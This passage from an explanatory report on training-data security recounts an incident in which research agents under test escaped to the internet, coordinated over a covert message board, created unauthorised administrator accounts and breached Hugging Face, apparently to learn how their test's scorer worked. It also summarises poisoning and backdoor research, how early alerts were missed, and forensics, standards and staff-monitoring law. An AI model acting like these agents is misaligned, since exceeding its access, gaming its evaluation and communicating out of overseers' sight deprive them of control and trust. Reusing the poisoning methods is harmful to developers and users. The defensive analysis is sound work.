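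The motive investigators attribute to the agents is weaker evidence. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That makes deliberate poisoning less likely, but an agent exploring a system can damage a file by accident.

### What a dataset's owner can check

After an intrusion, a hosting platform may not have old hashes it can trust for every dataset, but each owner can keep hashes of their own data. Suppose the phishing company stores its dataset on a platform that announces a break-in that lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company had published version 185 on 8 July and saved the file hashes in its separate log account.

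An engineer downloads the files again and recomputes their hashes. Every file whose hash matches the one from 8 July is the same as it was that day. For the rest, she compares the old and new contents and looks for a ticket that explains each change. If nobody at the company can explain a change, she restores the old copy of the file and keeps the new one as evidence.

The engineer's hash check doesn't prove that the nightly filters learned from clean data. If an intruder changed a label file on 11 July and restored it on 13 July, its hash would be correct again by the time she checked, but the filters trained on the two nights in between would have learned from the altered labels. To rule this out, she needs the hashes that the training jobs recorded when they loaded the files.

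She should also check any cached copies of the data. OpenAI reports that its agents replaced a trusted container image in one of its internal caches with their own version. It found no evidence that any other program used the replacement. This is again weaker than showing that none did, which a complete record of downloads from the cache could do.

### The early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing before they entered Hugging Face. Some of the agents had been leaving each other notes on an internal server for software packages.

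| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No response described in its report |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the package server | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
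| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests from accounts linked to the server | Began stopping the tests that day |

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Responders correctly traced the network scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. But agents in that test are supposed to attack software, so the scan may well have looked like normal work. A baseline built from earlier runs of such a test could also wrongly classify a scan as normal.

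On 5 July the responders had much stronger evidence, but they mostly treated it as a break-in to one server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the communication between agents. The responders repaired the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board.

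OpenAI gives two broader reasons. Behaviour like this didn't fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, so recognising it took several specialist teams. The company also monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and less in research tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

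OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it gave no false positive rate. Wijk and colleagues can't confirm the claim because their review didn't cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies.

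### Speed and short-lived identities

The investigators recorded 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July, or about 320 an hour. If a company sends its log's root hash to an outside witness once an hour, an agent working at that pace could take hundreds of actions between submissions. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one worker to controlling several clusters in less than 13 hours. A weekly review of the log would be far too late, so the software that raises an alert may also need to be able to suspend an account or freeze a dataset.

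Software can also spread its work across many identities. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack. If 700 agents had carried out the 17,613 recovered actions equally, each would have taken about 25. That is below the daily limit of 32 that the earlier volume check set for anna.k, so the check wouldn't have flagged any of them. (This is only an illustration, because the two counts come from different records.)

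New agents also have no history. If a company starts 500 agents for a task and deletes them an hour later, an alert on first-time editors will flag all 500, and the security team will soon turn the alert off. Comparing the whole task with earlier tasks of the same kind would work better. A task that normally corrects 2,000 labels should raise an alert if its agents together delete 300 messages, even if no agent deletes more than one.

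The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the intrusion used known techniques, but with new speed and autonomy. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and closer monitoring of accounts used by programs.

### Finding the person or team responsible

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

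Within a company, a log should make this much easier, but only if the agents have separate identities. OpenAI had given many of its research programs the same credential for the package server, and removed it from new programs after the July outage. Agents had also created their own accounts, and on 20 July responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that no employee had set up.

The phishing company could give every agent run its own credential, which expires when the run ends. For each run, it would record the model version, the assigned task, the person who started it and the team responsible. If an entry showed that run 8841 had changed 40 labels, the security team could find out within a minute that Anna had started the run to correct spelling in message subjects, and that the run therefore had no reason to change labels. The team would also know whom to call and which other runs to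 stop.

That doesn't mean Anna wanted the labels changed. She may have given a harmless instruction that the agent carried out badly, or the agent may have followed a note from another agent. Her exact instruction and the agent's messages would help tell these cases apart.

Agents also often leave a written account of their reasoning, which human insiders rarely do, but investigators can disagree about how to interpret it. Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read transcripts of the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

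Schneier asked why US authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the country's main computer crime law. A log can connect an action to the company that ran the agent, but a court would still have to decide what the people there knew and intended.

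## Poisoned data that arrives through permitted channels

When an outsider poisons data at its source, the developer's log shows only an ordinary download, so none of the alerts described so far would fire.

### Images replaced after indexing

Some image datasets list only web addresses and captions, because the images would be too expensive or legally risky to distribute. A developer downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker can exploit this delay in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They call the attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

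To measure how much an attacker could take over by buying expired domains, the researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked which were for sale. Four of their results:

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
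| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |

For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones aren't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so some of its domains had expired before its release.

The attack works only if people still download the images. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests they received. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (They served no images.)

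They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases, even though the captions were unchanged.

### Edits timed to precede a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers usually train on a snapshot rather than the live site. Wikipedia takes a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later.

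The program copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of the last copy − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot started at 00:00 and reached the article at 14:25, and the next one starts at 01:00, the attacker can expect it to reach the article at about 15:25. Carlini and colleagues found that such predictions were usually correct to within about 30 minutes. About a third of reversions took more than an hour, so many badly timed edits would also survive until the snapshot captured them.

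"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles into a snapshot, and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in the other languages studied. The researchers made no edits themselves. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale, but an attacker with a particular target may need only a few articles.

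### What has changed since 2023

Six of the image datasets now include a SHA-256 hash of each image. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to turn it on. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no such hashes.

For Wikipedia, they proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors undo from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report whether Wikimedia adopted either proposal.

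Meanwhile, researchers have found a route that requires neither an expired domain nor a timetable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment on a public web page would end up in a language model's training data. Of 181,857 pages in a large public web crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, and 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text. About 5.5% of those then passed the language and quality filters:

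3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would therefore have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final data, which is feasible with automation. The estimate comes from one filtering pipeline and doesn't account for spam protection that isn't visible in a page's code. Planted advertisements failed completely because the crawler's saved pages didn't include their text.

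### Records that reveal a replacement

Four records help a developer work out whether someone changed data at its source:

| Record | Who keeps it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hash at indexing | The dataset's maintainer | Which content the maintainer chose |
| Hash at download | The developer | Which content the developer received |
| Retrieval time | The developer | Who controlled the source at that moment |
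| Edit history | The website | Which edit added the text, and whether anyone undid it |

If the two hashes match, nobody replaced the file between indexing and download, though the maintainer may have indexed a poisoned file. Hashes usually differ for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC-3M images from 2018 with the images at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash.

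Suppose an attacker had spent $1,000 on this dataset and replaced 0.08% of it, or 2,640 images. An alert on every changed hash would have a precision of

2,640 / (2,640 + 1,800,000) ≈ 0.15%

Discarding every changed image would stop the attack but leave only a third of the dataset. Comparing perceptual hashes, which stay the same when someone resizes an image, would preserve more of the dataset, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

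Domain ownership records can narrow the search. To check whether anyone had already carried out the attack, the researchers looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. This left only three domains to investigate in CC-3M. One belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement, and the other two had not actually changed owners. The researchers found no sign of the attack in CC-3M or LAION-400M, but in LAION-400M they checked only a sample of the domains with changed images.

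The retrieval time shows which downloads a change in domain ownership affects. If a domain changed hands on 2 March, images the developer fetched on 1 March came from the old owner and those fetched on 9 March came from the new one. Without the retrieval time, the developer would have to distrust every image from that domain.

For Wikipedia, the relevant time is when the snapshot program copied the article, not when the developer downloaded the snapshot. Wikipedia doesn't list this time for each article, but the developer can compare the text with the article's earlier versions to find out which one is in the snapshot. If that version was live from 14:10 to 14:50 and a volunteer undid it as vandalism, the developer should replace the text. A program could check every article this way a week after the snapshot, but it would miss edits that looked plausible enough for volunteers to leave alone.

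All these checks depend on the maintainer giving everyone the same list. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing dataset lists in a log similar to Certificate Transparency, so that developers can detect a maintainer who gives some of them a different version.

### The 250-document experiment

Poisoning a language model may take far fewer documents than these web attacks could supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether poisoning a larger model takes more documents.

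The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In the main runs they used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

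To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They regarded an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

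The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. In one test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that made the model answer in German worked more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A small company that fine-tunes a language model on customer messages may therefore have to worry about a few dozen poisoned ones.

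The main experiment has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model was small by the standards of commercial chatbots. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, they planted the German backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and then almost eliminated it by training the model to answer German questions in English. The result is encouraging for backdoors that trigger harmful behaviour safety training already targets, but less so for those that trigger behaviour nobody has thought to train against.

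A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues), covers the whole process from poisoned web text to finished assistant. The researchers tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer by poisoning only the initial training data and using clean data afterwards. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate was 13.1% for the smallest model. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests.

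That attack poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, more than 200 times as many as the 250 documents contained. The largest model still ran the command in some cases when the share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the study of web comments, describes poison that made models favour one company over a rival. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, it shifted the preferences of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning, but only 2.6 points remained afterwards. Larger models kept less of the effect. One possible explanation for the difference between the studies is that fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions but rarely changes its response to an unusual trigger. In any case, the number 250 applies to one simple backdoor and isn't a general threshold for poisoning.

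### Why a volume alert misses 250 documents

Suppose a developer collects the 260 billion tokens over 100 days. If the average page has 1,000 tokens, the collection program saves 2.6 million pages a day. The daily total varies with a standard deviation of 5%, or 130,000 pages. Now an attacker gets all 250 poisoned pages into one day's collection:

250 / 130,000 ≈ 0.002 standard deviations

An alert set at two standard deviations would fire only at 260,000 extra pages, more than a thousand times as many as the attacker added. A steadier collection program wouldn't solve the problem, because even if the only variation came from pages arriving independently at random, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about √2,600,000 ≈ 1,600.

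Poisoned comments are even harder to count because they only lengthen pages that the program would have fetched anyway. The planted texts in the comment study averaged 37.5 words.

Reading a random sample doesn't help much either. A team that read 10,000 of the 260 million pages would come across at least one poisoned page with a probability of about

10,000 × 250 / 260,000,000 ≈ 1%

Counting pages by source works better against a careless attacker, because 250 new pages from a site that normally supplies ten would stand out. But an attacker who spreads the pages across 250 sites adds only one to each. The comment study suggests comparing each page with the copy from the previous crawl and treating new text from users as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so this can't identify an attack, but the developer can filter the new text more strictly or wait a few weeks before using it.

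The phishing company would also miss the outsider's 300 fake bank messages if he submitted ten a night among the usual 1,200. A separate count for each imitated bank might reveal them, but the company would have to set it up in advance.

### Tracing a wrong answer back to the training data

In May, a customer complains that the filter let through a message impersonating her bank. The investigator has one wrong prediction to work from, and any of the two million training messages might have caused it.

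Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for this situation:

1. Treat the whole training set as suspect.
2. Estimate how each example influenced the model, and group examples with similar influence.
3. Estimate how the wrong prediction would change if the model had never seen a particular group. If it wouldn't change, remove the group from the suspects.
4. Regroup the remaining examples and repeat until no more groups can be ruled out.

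Shan and colleagues report a precision of over 98.4% and a recall of 96.8% across the attacks they tested. The method also withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it. If it did equally well at the phishing company, the investigator would get about 295 suspects:

poisoned messages found = 300 × 96.8% ≈ 290
harmless messages flagged = 290 / 98.4% − 290 ≈ 5

Precision can be much higher than for the alerts in earlier sections because the search starts from a known failure. This is also the main limitation, since investigators have nothing to trace until someone triggers the backdoor. Ordinary mistakes by the filter can also be traced to influential training examples, so someone still has to read those examples and decide whether they are poisoned.

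Tracing is harder for large language models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes finding the training data that most influenced an answer as an open problem. The paper's method adjusts the model slightly towards the answer and slightly away from it, then measures how these adjustments change the model's ability to predict each training text. The texts with the largest changes are the most likely sources.

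This means running every candidate text through the model. As a rule of thumb, that takes about a third of the computing power needed to train on the same text, so searching a complete training set would take a very large amount of computation. A developer who can first narrow the candidates to, say, one month's web pages would avoid most of it.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to search completely. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method based on the model's internal representations of text. The researchers poisoned 250 of 5,000 examples, or one in 20, and the method found them with nearly 100% precision. Methods that compare how examples change the model's weights did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. The representation-based method might do much worse on the training data for Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, where about one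 token in 620,000 was poisoned.

Other researchers have adapted tracing to particular settings. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) looks for the training files that lead a model to suggest insecure code. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers models that several parties train together without sharing their data. Because the investigator can't inspect the training examples, the method looks for the participants responsible for the poisoning.

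### From a suspect message to its source

The activity log gave the phishing company no useful warning of the fake reports. It becomes much more valuable once tracing has produced a list of suspects, because the company can look up where each one came from. Here is an invented search for one message:

| Question | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did it enter the dataset? | Version lists | Version 88, on 2 April |
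| Which job imported it? | Import record | Job 5520, at 02:11 UTC |
| Which account wrote the file? | Storage log | Service account collector |
| Where did the job get it? | Import record | Customer report form |
| Who submitted it? | Report form's log | Customer account k-7731 |

With only the storage log, an investigator could trace a poisoned message no further than the collector account, which was doing its normal work. The import job therefore has to save each message's source along with its content.

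The investigator can then check what else the senders of the poisoned messages submitted. Suppose the 290 poisoned messages came from six customer accounts, all opened in the same week. Those accounts submitted 318 messages in total, including ten poisoned ones that tracing missed and 18 harmless ones. If the company removes all 318, it gets rid of all the poison and loses only the 18 harmless messages.

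The trail can end early, for example if the company overwrites its files every night. The training job's hash then shows that the filter learned from a version that no longer exists, but the hash helps only if the company finds an old backup to compare it with. Keeping old versions needn't take much space, because the company has to store an unchanged message only once.

Cleaning can also make poisoned text harder to trace to its source. If 40 websites carry the same text and a program removes the duplicates, the remaining copy may list only one source. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that about two thirds of planted claims survived such rewriting. The rewritten page has a new hash, so an investigator can't find the original unless the program recorded which page it rewrote.

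Even a complete trail covers only what is in the company's records, so the company would know which channel to close but not necessarily who used it. Account k-7731 may be registered to an e-mail address that somebody used for one week, and the buyer of an expired domain may have given a false name.

### Removing the poison

After the company withdraws the filters that its job records link to version 88 or later, it can publish a clean version. It can then train a new filter overnight and test it on fake bank messages. It should also block the six accounts before the next import, or the attacker can submit the messages again.

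Deleting the poisoned documents doesn't make an existing model safe, and the developer of a large language model may not be able to afford a complete retraining. Continuing to train on clean data is cheaper, but Souly and colleagues found that it weakened their German backdoor only slowly in some runs. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived every later stage of training.

Finding the documents still helps, because they often contain the trigger. Once developers know the trigger, they can test every model trained on those documents and block requests that contain it until a clean model is ready.

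## What standards and laws require, and the limits on monitoring staff

The phishing company could trace the fake reports to six customer accounts because it had kept the right records. None of the main AI security standards and laws clearly requires developers both to record every change to their training data and to have someone review those records. Those that require either usually require only the recording of changes. European employers also face limits on how closely they may monitor staff, and those limits favour some of the alerts described above over others.

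### Guidance from security agencies

The most direct advice on recording changes is in *AI Data Security*, which the NSA published in May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends a signed database with an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes". The guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and federal agencies. The agencies accept that a company may sometimes need to delete old material.

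They set no routine for reading the ledger. They recommend a full audit if the database fails its certificate check, regular audits of the training data for statistical bias, and a search for anomalous records before training. If Ben deleted the 300 bank messages under his own valid login, the database would still pass its certificate check and the remaining messages would look normal. The ledger would record his deletions, but nobody would be required to read it.

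The agencies also say, as a rule of thumb, that abrupt changes in a model's performance suggest an attack, while slow ones suggest data drift, the gradual change in the messages a filter receives after training. That may work for crude poisoning, but a company that waited for an abrupt drop would miss the omission attack by Barash and colleagues, which barely changed overall accuracy.

### The ETSI standard and the UK code

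The European standards body ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) states that developers "shall document and create an audit trail" that includes dataset management. Developers also need tools to track their data and control its versions.

The ETSI standard doesn't specify what an entry in the audit trail must contain. The phishing company might claim that its numbered dataset versions are enough, though they show which files changed but not which account changed them. But the standard lists incident response as one purpose of the trail, and a trail without account names would be little help with that.

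The rules on reading logs are weaker and apply instead to operators, the organisations that run an AI system. Operators "shall log system and user actions" but only "should analyse their logs", with data poisoning as one of the reasons. If a bank buys the phishing filter and runs it, the bank is the operator, and its log shows which e-mails the filter blocked, not who edited the training data at the company that made the filter. If that company runs the filter itself, it is both developer and operator, but the standard still only recommends that it read the log.

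ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from (they "shall" do so), and recommends that the documentation include the web address and time of retrieval (it "should"). ETSI explains that this documentation lets developers check whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data. It also recommends, but does not require, a log of changes to system prompts, the kind of text that somebody edited at xAI.

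National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. Adoption doesn't make it law, and the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it. The standard could still spread through contracts, because a company that follows it has to vet its outside providers and should make sure that they follow it too. A labelling contractor might then have to start keeping an audit trail to win work.

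The ETSI standard builds on the UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, which has much the same provisions on audit trails and logs. According to Wired-Gov, the government intends to update the code to match the standard.

### Time of day in NIST's controls

AC-2(12), a control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security measures, is the official text closest to an alert on night edits. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue, and procurement rules extend it to many contractors. Under AC-2(12), an organisation monitors accounts for "organization-defined atypical usage" and reports any it finds to people it has named. NIST's explanation, reproduced in csf.tools' *AC-2(12): Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage*, gives the examples of access at "certain times of the day" and from unusual locations.

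NIST counts those times as atypical only if they fall outside the person's normal pattern, rather than outside fixed office hours. This agrees with what Claes and colleagues concluded from the habits of programmers. The organisation also defines atypical use itself, so it could watch for first-time changes to a label folder and ignore the time of day.

AC-2(12) belongs only to the High baseline, the set of controls for systems whose failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires it for privileged accounts, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-2(12) Account Management*. That requirement would cover Ben's administrator account but probably not the annotators' accounts, although annotators change more labels than anyone else.

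An older version of the security controls from the non-profit Center for Internet Security also recommends, in control *16.13*, alerts when a user's logins depart from the usual time of day, workstation or duration. Like Elastic's rule, it covers logins but not the edits that follow.

Two more basic controls in SP 800-53 apply to every federal system. AU-2 requires the organisation to choose which events to log, and AU-6 requires it to review the resulting records at an interval it sets. But SP 800-53 doesn't name training data among the events, so an agency could review its login records every week while its cloud store logged no changes to files.

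### NIST's drafts for AI

A discussion draft that NIST (2026) issued in January would close much of this gap. It adapts SP 800-53 to organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. Monitoring tools would "track interactions with all data sets" used to develop and train the model. Automated methods would check for poisoning attempts, and alerts would go to the appropriate staff.

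Other parts of the draft would have helped in the cases described above. It suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity and restricting service accounts to specific datasets. It also counts software libraries and pipeline settings as part of the approved configuration, so the altered copy of PyTorch at ByteDance and a lowered junk-score threshold would both differ from what was approved.

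The draft assumes that the organisation already follows the Moderate baseline, which doesn't include AC-2(12). The proposed additions don't include it either, though NIST describes that list as incomplete. An organisation could therefore follow the current draft without checking what time people work.

NIST planned a full public draft by the end of June 2026, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), last updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer than the January outline. (The new title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.) NIST has also not yet published a separate volume for AI developers, probably the most relevant one for companies that train their own models.

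NIST may also extend its log management guide to cover model lifecycle events and data provenance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. These documents are voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. The example company's phishing filter probably isn't high-risk, in which case the three articles below wouldn't apply to it.

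Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Its stated purposes concern the system in operation, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after its sale. A hiring tool, for example, would have to record events that help people check how it treats applicants. The article doesn't mention recording who edited the past applications used to train the tool.

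Article 10 requires developers to have suitable practices for managing training data, covering its origin and steps such as "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating". A log of changes would be a natural way to show that these practices exist, but the article doesn't require one. A written procedure and a description of each dataset might be enough.

Article 15 requires the developer to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The same paragraph begins with attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which describes an intruder better than an employee with valid access. The sentence on poisoning has no such restriction, so it arguably covers Ben too. A developer could try to comply by checking only the data's content, but this would not reveal his deletions.

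An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed all three articles, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. The code's security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by an AI model. The measures include background checks, staff training and checks of the training data for signs of tampering. Most of the chapter is about preventing theft of the model, and it doesn't call for a log of data changes.

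| Text | Binding? | Who is covered | Data changes logged? | Review required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, 2025 | No | Mainly organisations that use AI | Recommended | Only after a failed certificate check |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only by contract | Developers, operators and those who control data | Audit trail required, contents open | Recommended, for operators' logs |
| UK code of practice | No | As for ETSI | As for ETSI | As for ETSI |
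| NIST SP 800-53 | For federal agencies and many contractors | Their information systems | If the organisation selects these events | Yes, of whatever it logs |
| NIST outline, January 2026 | No, draft | Users of predictive AI | Yes | Yes, largely automated |
| AI Act, Articles 10, 12 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers of high-risk systems | Not expressly | Not expressly |
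| EU code for general-purpose models | For those who sign | Developers of the most capable models | No | Of the data, not of a log |

A company that wants a stricter rule has to write its own. The phishing company could require someone without write access to the dataset to review every change made after the data freeze, before training starts. Reviewing the 20 late edits in the earlier example would take under two hours a month.

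### Necessity and proportionality under the GDPR

A log entry that names anna.k is personal data about Anna, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it. The usual legal basis for keeping such logs is the company's legitimate interest in security, provided that the monitoring is necessary for that purpose and Anna's interests don't outweigh the company's. Regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as a valid basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer.

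The GDPR also gives the company a reason to keep the log. Customers' e-mails are personal data too, and the regulation requires companies to protect such data against unlawful alteration and destruction. A company with no record of who changed two million customer messages might have trouble showing that it had protected them.

Necessity means that no less intrusive method would work about as well. The earlier figures can serve as a test. Suppose 50 people make the phishing company's 10,000 monthly edits:

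| Check | Alerts a month | Malicious edits caught, of 2 | What the company learns about staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits at night | About 1,200, or 24 per person | 1.2 | When each person works |
| Edits after the data freeze | 20 | 1 | Who made a late change |

The freeze alert catches almost as many malicious edits as the night alert and disturbs far fewer people, so the company would struggle to justify the night alert on its own. Comparing file hashes with a trusted list is even less intrusive because it involves no personal data until a file doesn't match. A company could start with such checks and reserve individual baselines for the few accounts that could do the most damage, such as Ben's.

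The regulation also limits how long a company may keep personal data, but an investigator may need entries from three years ago, as in the Microsoft token case. The company should therefore choose a retention period it can explain. It might keep records of changes to training data for as long as any model trained on that data is in use, and delete records of ordinary reads after a few months.

The GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects that involve no human judgement, so an employer generally may not dismiss someone purely because of a computer's score. At a precision of 0.1%, only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, so such a dismissal would nearly always be a mistake.

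The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of workers. A program that learns Anna's working hours and scores her departures from them could fall into that category, depending on how the company intends to use the scores. From December 2027, the strict rules might therefore apply to the software that protects the phishing filter's training data but not to the filter itself. The employer would then also have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the software.

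### The UK regulator's guidance

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. Under the guidance, employers should choose the least intrusive means, tell workers what they collect and why, and consult them unless there is a good reason not to. Employers must complete a written impact assessment before any monitoring that is likely to put workers' rights at high risk. Secret monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime.

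The ICO notes that people expect more privacy at home than in the office. An annotator who works from home may also share her internet connection with her family. The labelling tool needs to record which labels she changed, but it doesn't need to take screenshots. The company could also store the country she connects from instead of her full network address, though investigators would then have less evidence if they suspected that her password had been stolen.

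NIST similarly says of its own control that data an organisation collects to identify atypical usage may reveal "previously unknown information about the behavior of individuals" (myctrl.tools, *AC-2(12) Account Monitoring For Atypical Usage*). The draft guidelines in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) add that AI tools used for defence should handle logs in line with privacy obligations. This would apply to a language model that reads the phishing company's log, as one did at Hugging Face.

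### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A labelling tool that records who made each edit and when would therefore need the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

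If the phishing company opened an office in Berlin with a works council, it would need to negotiate with the council before turning on the label alert there. The negotiation would take time, and staff, possibly including an insider, would learn what the company records. The company could describe the categories of data and who sees them without disclosing the exact alert thresholds.

An agreement with the works council doesn't make every kind of monitoring lawful. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court struck down rules under which an insurer continuously recorded the individual work of its claims staff. That year it also refused to let an employer use evidence from a program that had logged a web developer's every keystroke, because the employer had installed it without a specific suspicion of serious wrongdoing. In 2023, however, the court held that an employer could rely on openly recorded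 video of deliberate misconduct even if the recording had partly broken data protection rules.

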